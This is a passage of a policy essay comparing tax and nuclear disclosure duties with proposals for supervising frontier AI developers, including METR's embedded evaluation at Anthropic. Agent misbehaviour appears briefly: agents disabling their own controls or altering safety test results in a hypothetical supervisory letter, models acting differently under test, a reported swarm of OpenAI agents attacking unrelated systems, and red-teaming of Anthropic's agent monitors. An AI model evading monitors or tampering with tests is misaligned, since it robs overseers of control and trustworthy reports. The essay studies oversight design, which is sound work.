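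The Dutch scheme, horizontal monitoring, also dates from 2005. Huiskers-Stoop's *The Effectiveness of Horizontal Tax Monitoring* (2015) contrasts it with traditional monitoring, in which the tax authority stands above the taxpayer. Under the Dutch scheme, the company volunteers relevant tax information and gets certainty in return. Den Hollander's *Formele aspecten van horizontaal toezicht* (2022) adds that the authority adapts its checks for participants and now signs individual agreements only with the largest businesses.

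These agreements rely on a tax control framework, the company's own system for finding and managing tax risks. Under the newer rules, the company audits itself, shares the results and meets the authority periodically to discuss them, according to the tax adviser Meijburg's *Horizontal Monitoring Dutch Tax and Customs Administration*. The issues the two sides treat as important therefore depend heavily on the results of the company's own checks.

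A Dutch company doesn't have to join horizontal monitoring to have a relationship with the tax authority. In slides on Dutch practice, Verouden explains that every large taxpayer has a dedicated account team and that any taxpayer can ask for a view on an uncertain issue.

### The UK rule on uncertain tax treatment

Schedule 17 of the *Finance Act 2022* applies to returns due on or after 1 April 2022. It applies to companies and partnerships with UK turnover of more than £200 million or UK assets of more than £2 billion in the previous financial year. A company in a group counts the group's combined figures. The schedule covers corporation tax, VAT and income tax, including the tax employers deduct from wages.

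A business must notify HMRC of an amount in its return if either of two triggers applies:

- Its accounts include a provision for the probability that a different tax treatment will apply.
- Its treatment relies on an interpretation of the law that differs from HMRC's known position.

The tax advantage must also exceed £5 million over 12 months, compared with the treatment HMRC would expect. Suppose a company deducts £12 million for refurbishing shops, contrary to HMRC's guidance. At the main corporation tax rate of 25%, this saves it £3 million, so it does not have to notify HMRC. But if it deducts another £12 million for warehouses on substantially the same reasoning in the same return, the two savings add up to £6 million and it must report both.

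HMRC's position counts as known if it is apparent from published material or from the business's own dealings with HMRC. According to *UTT13200*, a page of HMRC's staff manual, those dealings can include discussions with a Customer Compliance Manager. Two companies could therefore take the same tax position on a question that no published guidance covers, and only the one whose Customer Compliance Manager had already disagreed with that position would have to notify HMRC.

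A supervisor's letter had the same effect at the invented Birch Bank, where it made a routine error notifiable. The tax rule states this effect explicitly, but banks have to infer it from what a regulator would "reasonably expect".

### How a conversation replaces a formal notice

A business doesn't have to notify HMRC if it can reasonably conclude that HMRC already has all, or substantially all, of the information the notice would contain. The information can reach HMRC by any means, including a conversation.

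Under HMRC's *UTT16200*, the company gives its HMRC manager the details it would have put in the notice. HMRC recommends that the company say it is doing this to avoid a formal notification, and that it keep a record. HMRC then confirms in writing that the exemption applies. A disclosure doesn't count if the company buries the point among many documents, and the company must report any later change to the transaction or its tax treatment.

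In one of HMRC's examples, a company tells its HMRC manager during a regular call that it plans to claim tax credits for research projects that may not qualify under HMRC's guidance. The manager asks for more details and explains which claims HMRC would accept. The company disagrees and claims for all the projects anyway. It is still exempt because it has told HMRC everything relevant, and the duty doesn't require it to accept HMRC's view of the law.

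In another example, a property developer loses the exemption. It has asked its HMRC manager about VAT on a building, but the intended occupier then changes, and the new one might count as a financier of the development. HMRC doesn't know this, so the earlier conversation no longer covers all the relevant facts.

A company doesn't need its own manager to use the exemption. Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, reported that 300 to 400 businesses covered by the rule had no manager and would use a support team instead. In HMRC's third example, a company without a manager discusses the VAT on a food product with a specialist appointed for the purpose, rejects the specialist's view and still qualifies for the exemption.

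HMRC proposed a tighter exemption in its consultation *Opportunities to Extend Uncertain Tax Treatment* (2026). A business would have to hold confirmation that HMRC knew about the uncertainty. This would prevent arguments about who said what on a call, but a company that had disclosed the uncertainty would have to wait for a reply. Large businesses have complained for years about slow replies from HMRC managers.

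### Why relationships were not enough

About half of the tax that HMRC estimates it loses from large businesses, £2.9 billion or so in 2023-24, comes from differences over what the law means. Tax returns don't reveal all of these differences, and HMRC sometimes found them too late to resolve properly. HMRC's *Notification of Uncertain Tax Treatment policy evaluation report* (2025) says that few businesses had kept uncertain positions to themselves, but that the sums involved were large. HMRC also thought it unfair that open companies faced questions that less open ones avoided.

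A manager can make it easy for a willing company to talk, but has much less influence over one that benefits from staying silent. An article in Tax Adviser objected that the new duty would burden businesses that were already cooperating. Under the exemption, those businesses can mostly carry on as before, which resolves much of the objection.

Parliament did not choose an open-ended duty. HMRC considered seven triggers for notification and cut them to three. The third of these would have required notice whenever there was a substantial possibility that a court would find the treatment wrong. The government dropped it as too subjective, because businesses would have found it hard to tell when they had to notify. Most of those businesses had an HMRC manager they could ask, so the government evidently didn't think this relationship would make a vague test workable.

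The narrower rule misses some novel matters, which are the main reason for having an open-ended duty and are proving the hardest to write into this one. If a company sells a new kind of product that HMRC's guidance doesn't cover, and makes no provision in its accounts, neither trigger applies, however doubtful the tax treatment. In its 2026 consultation, HMRC proposed a new trigger for cases where there is more than one credible interpretation and HMRC's view is unknown. It accepted that this would require judgement and might produce notices it didn't need. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, opposed the trigger in *Opportunities to extend the notification of uncertain tax treatment (UTT) regime* (2026).

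The penalties are also small. A business that fails to notify pays £5,000 the first time, £25,000 the second and £50,000 after that. Staying silent is worth £50,000 to a company, ten times the first penalty, if it reduces HMRC's chance of recovering £5 million by one percentage point. Companies that notify probably do so for other reasons, such as a policy of obeying the law or a wish to keep a low risk rating.

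### What the evaluations found

By the end of March 2025, businesses had notified HMRC of uncertain positions worth more than £900 million in tax, with a median of £15 million. HMRC had not known about some of them, which is good evidence that a duty can bring out information HMRC had not obtained through its relationships with companies. HMRC had not resolved any of the cases, so it is unknown how much tax the duty will raise. HMRC also accepts that it would have found some of the positions anyway and may agree with the company on others.

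Businesses had submitted just over 30 notices by January 2026, nearly four years after the rule began, whereas roughly 600 investigations started from companies' disclosures in 2024-25 alone. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *The curious case of uncertain tax treatments in the UK* argues that engagement is weak and declining. But the count alone doesn't show whether businesses are hiding uncertain positions, avoiding them or discussing them with their HMRC managers.

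Survey and interview evidence doesn't settle the matter either. In a survey that began about five months after the rule took effect, 36% of large businesses agreed that the rule had made them more likely to approach HMRC about uncertain treatments. Among those that didn't agree, 54% said they already engaged enough. None of the 18 businesses that researchers interviewed in 2024 said they took the kind of position the rule was meant to expose.

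Some mid-sized businesses without a manager have submitted notices. This is weak evidence against the strongest reading of "precondition", that a duty fails without a standing relationship. It is weak because the tax rule has defined triggers and a monetary threshold, and these businesses had a support team to consult.

The National Audit Office was much more positive about the relationships themselves. It called dedicated managers key to HMRC's success with large businesses, and reported that the large business directorate collected or protected £95 in tax for every £1 of staff pay, compared with £25 across HMRC's compliance work. But HMRC staff will usually find more money in an hour spent on a huge company than in an hour on a small one, with or without a good relationship. TaxWatch's *Big corporates* adds that a rising yield raises the question of how much tax the largest companies are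 avoiding.

A company can also be open without being compliant. Nicole Newbury, who runs HMRC's large business directorate, told the Public Accounts Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the company longest in HMRC's programme for high-risk businesses has an aggressive tax strategy, yet is "probably one of the most co-operative customers" that HMRC works with. The company's disclosure gives HMRC the chance to challenge its strategy, but the company hasn't changed it.

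In *Tax supervision made to measure* (Belastingdienst, 2012), a committee chaired by Stevens reviewed horizontal monitoring in the Netherlands. The committee backed the approach for very large businesses but doubted that it would benefit both sides as intended once the tax authority extended it to smaller ones. Individual account management took a lot of staff time, and medium-sized firms struggled to build adequate control systems. The committee also found that the authority's information systems were inadequate for measuring the scheme's effects, so its endorsement rests more on judgement than on results.

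According to the International Tax Review's *TIGTA gives Compliance Assurance Process positive marks*, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed the American scheme favourably and suggested that the IRS consider charging participants a fee. Companies might well pay for early certainty, but that would show that they value the scheme, not that they disclose anything they would otherwise have hidden.

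### Who joins a voluntary scheme

Companies that already intend to be open have the least to lose by joining. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 companies are candid and volunteer 90% of their uncertain matters, while the other 40 are guarded and volunteer 30%. If 50 candid companies and five guarded ones join, members will volunteer about 85% of their uncertain matters and non-members about 43%, so the scheme will look very effective even if it changes nobody's behaviour.

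Entry conditions make this worse. The IRS excludes companies that file frequent claims, and new applicants can have no more than three tax years under examination. The Dutch authority reduces self-selection by approaching every business in its top 100, but it scores them on entry criteria that include transparency.

The UK largely avoids the problem of businesses choosing whether to join, because HMRC assigns managers mainly by size and complexity. But this means hardly any businesses without managers are similar enough to compare with those that have them. The closest available comparison is with the 300 to 400 businesses that owe the same duty but have no manager, though they may have simpler tax affairs.

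HMRC could soon produce better evidence. Newbury told MPs in May 2026 that in September HMRC would begin three trials of extending the cooperative approach to more businesses. If HMRC chose the businesses at random and compared the number of disclosures they made with the number made by businesses not chosen, it could directly measure the effect of a named official. If it chose the businesses that seemed keenest to cooperate, the results would have the same flaw as those from the voluntary schemes.

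## Proposals to supervise frontier AI developers as banks are supervised

The main proposals for supervising frontier AI developers would first give officials access to the companies and power over them. They go into much less detail about what a company should volunteer. The UK followed the same order in supervising large businesses' taxes. These businesses had tax officials assigned to them for sixteen years before Parliament required them to report uncertain tax positions.

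### A ban on training without a supervisor

Wills proposes a law prohibiting companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. A supervised company would send officials regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. Officials could also observe internal meetings, and ask for more information when something worried them.

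At first, supervisors might mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. Wills thinks this suits a field where the worst risks are still speculative, because the government can build expertise before it writes rigid rules.

The prohibition would give every developer under the law a supervisor, so none would be in the position of a small UK broker. A government could therefore add an open-ended disclosure duty to Wills's scheme without worrying about companies that had no supervisor to ask.

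Wills relies mainly on officials asking for information, though. He expects them to find out about capabilities that a developer hasn't announced and how it uses AI tools in its own work. Officials tend to ask about things they already suspect, and a duty to volunteer information would help them learn about things they don't.

In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that supervision should be used only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the hardest to establish, because California's reporting law dates only from 2025 and nobody yet knows what lighter regulation can achieve.

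Wills admits that supervisors may defer to companies that can pay far more than the government, use their discretion arbitrarily, or use it so vigorously that they block useful products. He also admits that their remit may grow and that hackers may target the information they hold. His main safeguards are to cover only the developers of the most capable systems, concentrate on the most serious risks, protect information well and hire capable people. These are sensible aims, but legislators could later widen the remit.

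### Continuous attention from a dedicated team

Bennett builds on Wills and recommends combining supervision as Wills defines it, continuous monitoring and teams that each focus on one company. To monitor a company, supervisors would read frequent reports, receive some data automatically and meet staff routinely. They would also occasionally examine one subject in depth, for example by trying to repeat a surprising safety test.

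Supervisors would mostly judge whether the company manages its risks well, and would look at the risks directly when the company's account seemed inadequate. Bennett thinks supervisors should be able to see whatever the company's own safety team relies on. That could include models' written reasoning, records of their output and versions of the models that don't refuse dangerous requests.

A dedicated team would also learn how one company's technology works, what its culture is like and whom to ask. That knowledge would make even a short, vague warning from the company useful, as one from JPMorgan could have been in 2012.

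Such close supervision is expensive, and Bennett finds it in full only in finance and nuclear power. He gives three reasons for wanting it: companies learn to game predictable reports, outsiders struggle to understand complex firms, and safety can deteriorate between inspections. To justify the expense, accidents must also be very damaging and the firms must be few. The United States has 54 nuclear plants and eight bank groups under the Federal Reserve's most intensive programme, and Bennett counts three to six American frontier AI companies.

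Speed seems to be the strongest reason in the case of AI. Bennett expects the most serious risks to arise while a company uses its newest models in-house to develop the next ones, possibly months before any release, so an inspection timed for the release would come too late.

The case from precedent is weaker. Bennett acknowledges that finance and nuclear power may have acquired their regimes for political reasons, so the regimes' existence doesn't prove they are worth the money. He is also unsure whether AI companies are especially prone to gaming regulation.

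Bennett considers it optional for supervisors to have an office inside the company. The US OCC stations examiners in large banks, while UK regulators generally don't, and supervisors can do almost all their work on banks remotely. He expects the same for AI companies, except that supervisors should examine a model's inner workings at the company's offices, for security. JPMorgan's losses support his view, because examiners stationed at the bank missed the warning signs.

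### Regulating companies instead of models

A law that requires supervision has to specify whom it covers. Wills suggests starting with computing power or another technical measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base coverage on characteristics of the company instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

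They argue that the computing power used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to what it can do. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a recent Californian bill. Some risks don't come from a particular model. A developer might fail to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies, or employ someone who sabotages its safety systems. A law that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities would be worse still, because it would give companies a reason not to look for those capabilities.

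Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would also change what a developer has to disclose. Developers constantly adjust and combine existing models, so if the law requires a report on each new model, people will argue about what counts as new. Under the proposal, a developer would instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found and the precautions it has taken. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whatever it called that decision.

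This removes the argument about what counts as new, but companies would still need to know how large a gain their regulator wanted to hear about, and a supervisor could tell them. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse supervision, however. They present possible requirements ranging from simple transparency to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear plants, and take no position on which to adopt.

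The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has moved between the two approaches. Its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended selecting developers for review instead of individual models. Its detailed plan that August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), covers a company only if it has spent $100 million on training in the past year and has at least begun training a model with 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that spent $1.5 billion on research but built only smaller, more capable models would fall under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law but not under this plan.

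Companies could stay under a spending threshold by splitting their spending between subsidiaries, though banking law already deals with this by looking at who controls them. A harder problem would arise if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers that spend less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that, and dedicated supervision would not solve it either, because such supervision depends on there being few firms.

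### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

People who imagine officials working inside AI companies often have in mind the resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who keep offices at nuclear power plants. Nuclear operators also owe the NRC something close to an open-ended disclosure duty, so the industry is a useful case for studying how such a duty works alongside resident inspectors.

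The duty is in a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.9(b), which dates from 1987. The official text in the eCFR requires an operator to notify the NRC within two working days if it identifies information as having "a significant implication for public health and safety" or for national security. The duty excludes anything that other rules already require the operator to report, so it covers what is not on the lists of reportable events, much as Principle 11 does.

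But an operator breaks this rule only if it has identified the information as significant. It doesn't have to work out what the NRC expects, and could comply without ever having met an inspector. The drawback is that an operator can avoid having anything to report by never investigating a worrying sign. Principle 11 is harder to avoid this way, because the regulator's reasonable expectations don't depend on whether the firm has thought about the problem.

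The inspector at the plant has little formal role in the duty. The operator sends its notice to the head of the NRC's regional office. An inspector's remarks about what the regulations mean do not bind the NRC, because another rule says that only a written interpretation by its General Counsel does. That rule will lapse on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends it. But if an inspector points out that something looks dangerous, the operator would find it hard to deny having recognised the danger.

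The inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio didn't recognise it either. In early March 2002, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the water, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

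Nuclear Engineering International reported that an NRC team later found evidence of the corrosion going back to at least 1998. The resident inspectors had seen some of this evidence, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. They knew about acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with the same material, and one inspector saw a picture of rust and acid on the lid during refuelling in 2000. They didn't fully pass this information on because they didn't know that these signs could indicate a serious problem.

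Other NRC staff had the knowledge that the inspectors lacked. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes tests in which leaking acid corroded steel at about four inches a year, a result few NRC staff knew about. At that rate, acid could get through the lid in about 20 months. The plant ran for about 22 months between its refuelling in April 2000 and its shutdown in February 2002.

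The NRC also consistently rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a "good performer", which meant fewer inspections and questions. In 2001, after finding cracked tubes at a similar plant, the NRC asked operators to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even the NRC's own estimate exceeded the level of risk it generally accepted.

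Although the NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the auditors' report was not balanced, its own task force had already concluded that the damage was preventable and that the agency had failed to put together information it had. The auditors' report is good evidence about the inspectors. It is poor evidence about whether FirstEnergy concealed anything, because the auditors did not examine the company's conduct while the NRC and the Justice Department were still investigating it.

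An examiner at an AI company could easily be in the same position. They might notice, for example, that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, without knowing that a specialist elsewhere had linked that behaviour to something more serious. A government that copied the use of resident inspectors would also need specialists who studied each problem across all the companies, and a reliable way for the two groups to talk.

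Resident inspectors may not be the most demanding part of nuclear oversight. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, who called the reviews by INPO, an industry body, "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". His praise deserves some caution because the NRC is reducing its own inspections, having approved a leaner programme in March 2026, according to Nuclear News. Still, his comment suggests that the usual comparison leaves out much of what keeps nuclear plants safe.

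### How many supervisors, and who would pay them

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank groups, according to Bennett. If each of three to six AI developers had a team of that size, the government would need between 45 and 120 supervisors.

Other assumptions give larger totals. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a year at a supervised company, examiners work in teams of 10 to 12 and the company is the twelfth developer to come under the law. The OCC's team at JPMorgan in 2012 was several times larger than the teams in the scenario.

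| Basis for the estimate | Supervisors per company | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's figures | 15–20 | 3–6 | 45–120 |
| Bennett's teams, with the number of developers from Ball and Ramakrishnan | 15–20 | 5–10 | 75–200 |
| The fictional scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation | 10–12 | 12 | 120–144 |
| Teams as large as the OCC's at JPMorgan | About 65 | 3–6 | 195–390 |

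Most of these figures leave out managers, lawyers and the specialists who would test models. In the fictional scenario, a separate group from a national laboratory does the testing. Even so, the total is small for a government, given that the PRA has well over a thousand posts.

Cost need not rule out this kind of supervision. If each supervisor cost $600,000 a year including overheads, an invented figure that is very high for a public official, a team of 20 would cost $12 million a year. That is 1.2% of the $1 billion in research spending that would bring a company under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law. Financial regulators usually charge the firms they oversee, and Bennett's model could be funded the same way.

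Finding the staff would be harder. A few months before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve still had fewer supervisors for it than it wanted. Bank supervision is an established profession, but hardly anyone has supervised an AI developer, and people who understand the technology can work for the developers instead. Wills accepts that the pay gap is stark and that governments often won't match industry salaries, but he hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract talented people.

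A supervisory team may attract some recruits, especially people who already worry about AI risks. But it also has to keep them, because much of a dedicated supervisor's value lies in what they remember about the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the regulator its own funding and hiring authority, perhaps by using the special pay rules of a national laboratory. That seems more dependable than asking every recruit to accept a large pay cut.

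The same plan predicts that government will eventually run short of capacity before it runs short of expertise, and would then let accredited private bodies carry out some of the checks. Government itself would still judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. This is a reasonable way to divide the work if staff are scarce, because the people who make that judgement need to know the company best.

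### A letter about automated research

The letter below, modelled on those the PRA sends to large banks, illustrates what a supervisor might write to an AI developer about automated research, in which AI agents build and test the next models. The letter, the company (Rowan AI) and the numerical thresholds are invented. The quarterly reports, the four-day deadline and several of the measures come from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

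In a hypothetical letter to the chief executive of Rowan AI, a supervisor notes that the company's agents now run many of the tests it uses to decide whether a model is safe. The supervisor is relying on a statement by Rowan's head of research, made at a meeting on 3 June, that people check 20% of the results. Each quarter, Rowan must report what share of its research computing goes to agents working on their own and what share of their results a person examines, with separate figures for training data, model design, experiments and safety testing. It must tell the supervisor within four business days if the agents' share in any of these areas rises by ten percentage points since its last report, or if people check less than 15% of safety test results. It must phone its lead supervisor within 24 hours if an agent disables a control on its own behaviour or alters a safety test result, even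 if no harm follows. Rowan must also promptly report anything else that makes its chief safety officer doubt whether agents should have this much freedom. Two sentences are enough for this report, and the supervisor will ask for the rest. Rowan must not send model weights or training code; if the supervisor needs to see them, it will come to Rowan. The supervisor will not penalise Rowan for a truthful report alone, and the letter expires in six months unless the supervisor renews it.

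Much of this letter doesn't require a standing relationship. A published rule could require the quarterly figures from every developer, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes. The 15% threshold does depend on the relationship, because it follows from what Rowan said in June. The fourth item depends on it most, because a two-sentence warning is useful only to someone who knows how Rowan works.

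Suppose that in July Rowan gives its agents more of the safety testing. Their share of the computing rises from 30% to 38%, and the share of their results that people check falls from 20% to 16%. Neither change reaches a threshold. But if results are proportional to computing, agents now do about 32% of all safety testing without any human check, up from 24%. Rowan would have to report this promptly only if its chief safety officer was worried.

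A supervisor who saw the next quarterly figures could lower the thresholds in the following letter. The regulator could have set a better threshold from the start by combining the two measures. An open-ended item is most useful for combinations that nobody thought of, and it works only if someone at the company notices them and cares.

### What could go wrong with such a letter

Bennett concedes that AI has no agreed measure of risk equivalent to value at risk for banks or the estimated frequency of core damage for nuclear plants, but argues that this makes flexible supervision more attractive than fixed rules. The letter's questions partly avoid the problem because they are about activity instead of risk, and Rowan can count computing hours without knowing how dangerous they are.

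The reported share of results that people check can also mislead. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results a week and people check 200 of them for ten minutes each, which takes about 33 hours. If the agents then produce 10,000 results and the same people still check 20% in 33 hours, each result they check gets one minute. The reported share is still 20%, but the checking is far less thorough. Americans for Responsible Innovation anticipates this problem by asking whether the volume and speed of the work still allow a person to assess it properly. An official would have to watch some of the checking to answer that question.

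Agreed measures of risk are less of an advantage than they appear. JPMorgan's value-at-risk figure and the NRC's numerical risk estimate for Davis-Besse were both misleading. Lacking a measure is a bigger problem when officials must decide whether to stop something. They can ask to hear about a change without knowing how dangerous it is, but they would struggle to justify delaying a release on the same evidence.

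AI research may also move too fast for any cycle of meetings and letters. An AI developer could reorganise its whole research process several times in the two years between the PRA's formal reviews of a bank. Reports triggered by events reduce this problem, because Rowan would have four business days to report a large change instead of up to three months. A team that knows the company might notice the change sooner. In the scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the lead examiner sees that a safety evaluation that used to take six weeks now takes two, and asks why.

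Early notice of a change is of limited use if supervisors respond slowly, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. In the scenario, the developer gives 45 days' notice before it uses a new model in-house, and evaluators normally have 30 days to object. The full plan also includes emergency orders that take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court. These deadlines force officials to decide, which may be more valuable for AI than frequent meetings. However, an understaffed team could let a dangerous model through by running out of time.

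Secrets shared with a regulator could be stolen from the regulator as well as from the company. Bennett proposes keeping the most sensitive material at the company and sending supervisors there, as the letter does. But a rival or a foreign government could still learn from Rowan's quarterly figures how quickly the company was automating its research, so the regulator would have to guard them closely. Rotating supervisors between companies, a common precaution against capture, would also send people who know one developer's methods to supervise its competitors. Longer postings, or a period in another part of government between companies, would reduce that risk but require more staff.

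The remaining problem is arbitrary discretion, which Wills acknowledges is in tension with the rule of law. Rowan could receive a demanding letter because its supervisor was anxious or disliked the company, while a competitor with the same practices received none. Putting the demands in writing helps, because Rowan can challenge the letter and other officials can compare it with letters to similar companies. The NRC's rule that only its General Counsel can issue binding interpretations limits discretion more, but a regulator that sent every expectation through its lawyers would lose much of the speed that makes supervisors useful.

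Governments can also exercise discretion without supervisors. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. The group proposes that developers publish in advance the conditions under which they would stop, and that the regulator hold them to those conditions. This would make a halt more predictable, although someone would still have to judge whether a developer had met the conditions.

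A supervisor's discretion over reporting is much less dangerous than discretion over releases. If Rowan's supervisor asks for an unnecessary figure, the company loses a few hours of staff time, and it can supply the figure while it appeals. If the supervisor wrongly delays a model, Rowan could lose months of revenue. A legislature that distrusts its officials could therefore let supervisors decide what a developer must report, but require a senior official or a court to approve anything that stops the developer's work.

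## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, though no law requires it. The evaluators see information that the companies don't publish, and one group has been reviewing Anthropic's claims about risk for more than a year. But neither company owes its evaluators a duty like Principle 11. The opposite is true of most small UK firms, which have an open-ended duty to their regulator but hardly any relationship with it.

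### A precedent from banking

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known case for such arrangements in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was worried that AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly and outsiders to be able to check that they were doing so.

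Amodei's first proposal was therefore for every frontier developer to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He committed Anthropic to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.

He wrote that the idea had a precedent in banking, which "sometimes involves regulatory 'supervisors' embedded along with employees". "Sometimes" is accurate, since UK regulators generally don't station staff inside banks. The comparison works well for access but less well for everything else, because a bank doesn't choose its supervisors and can't ask them to leave.

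The legislation Amodei outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would narrow that difference. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the industry as a whole. He called this an early outline. Anthropic would benefit if its competitors had to bear the same costs, but that is no reason to think the requirements are bad.

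### What Anthropic gave METR

Amodei had in mind evaluators like the staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. According to Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, they can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

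Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who can tell the public their conclusions.

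METR already knew Anthropic fairly well. METR's *Updates* page lists a review of an Anthropic risk report from October 2025 and several more in 2026. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Each review gave Anthropic a better idea of what METR would ask for next, much as a bank learns from its supervisors' questions.

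The reviews also seem to have influenced what Anthropic told the public. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was low. In the second, METR took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to its public report. METR had no legal power to demand changes, so this is modest evidence that an evaluator can improve a company's disclosures just by commenting on them.

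### Eleven weeks of evidence

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, headcount and the use of AI.

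That is about 28 weeks of one person's time. The OCC's roughly 65 examiners at JPMorgan would have worked as many hours in just over two days. JPMorgan was a much bigger organisation and METR was studying a single question, but the gap is still very large.

Nearly all the work also took place before Anthropic announced the new access for six people, so the assessment is better evidence of what METR could learn under its earlier terms than of what employee-like access adds.

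Those earlier terms were already generous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and made researchers available to explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it provided more than METR had expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and it was not given access to them.

One useful item was the date when most Anthropic employees could start using each model. Outsiders can't learn this date from public launches, and a model that the company never releases has no public launch. A company also might not think to volunteer the date. METR saw its value because it was trying to measure the rate of progress, and it had people at Anthropic to ask.

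Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. The main benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

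In informal polls, Anthropic employees gave a much higher figure, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and Brinsa points out that a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. An evaluator who relied only on staff opinions would have badly overestimated the speedup.

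### A public "not yet" and a private "plausible"

The most revealing part of METR's work was a comparison that required inside access to Anthropic. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

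METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling this roughly two rather than less than two.

Anthropic's public sentence was not false, and on a simple reading METR's later estimate fits it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration it found. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. This agreement is only weak support, because METR's estimate is for the improvement of models in October, while Anthropic's sentence was about the speed of research a few months earlier.

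The public version left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was about whether the true figure was above or below that. These details mattered for a second question, whether AI's role in research had become large enough to call for more caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

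A regulated firm could have got into trouble with the FCA over a similar omission, because an official interested in a factor of two would surely expect to hear that the firm thought it might have exceeded that factor. But Anthropic was not writing to a regulator. Its relationship with METR led it to share a fuller, more candid account than it gave the public, and METR then told the public that the two accounts differed.

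The correction took months. The private report dates from August and METR's comparison from November, and Anthropic's researchers may have moved on to better models in between. A supervisor who received the private report the day it was finished could have asked about it that week.

### Evidence that readers can't see

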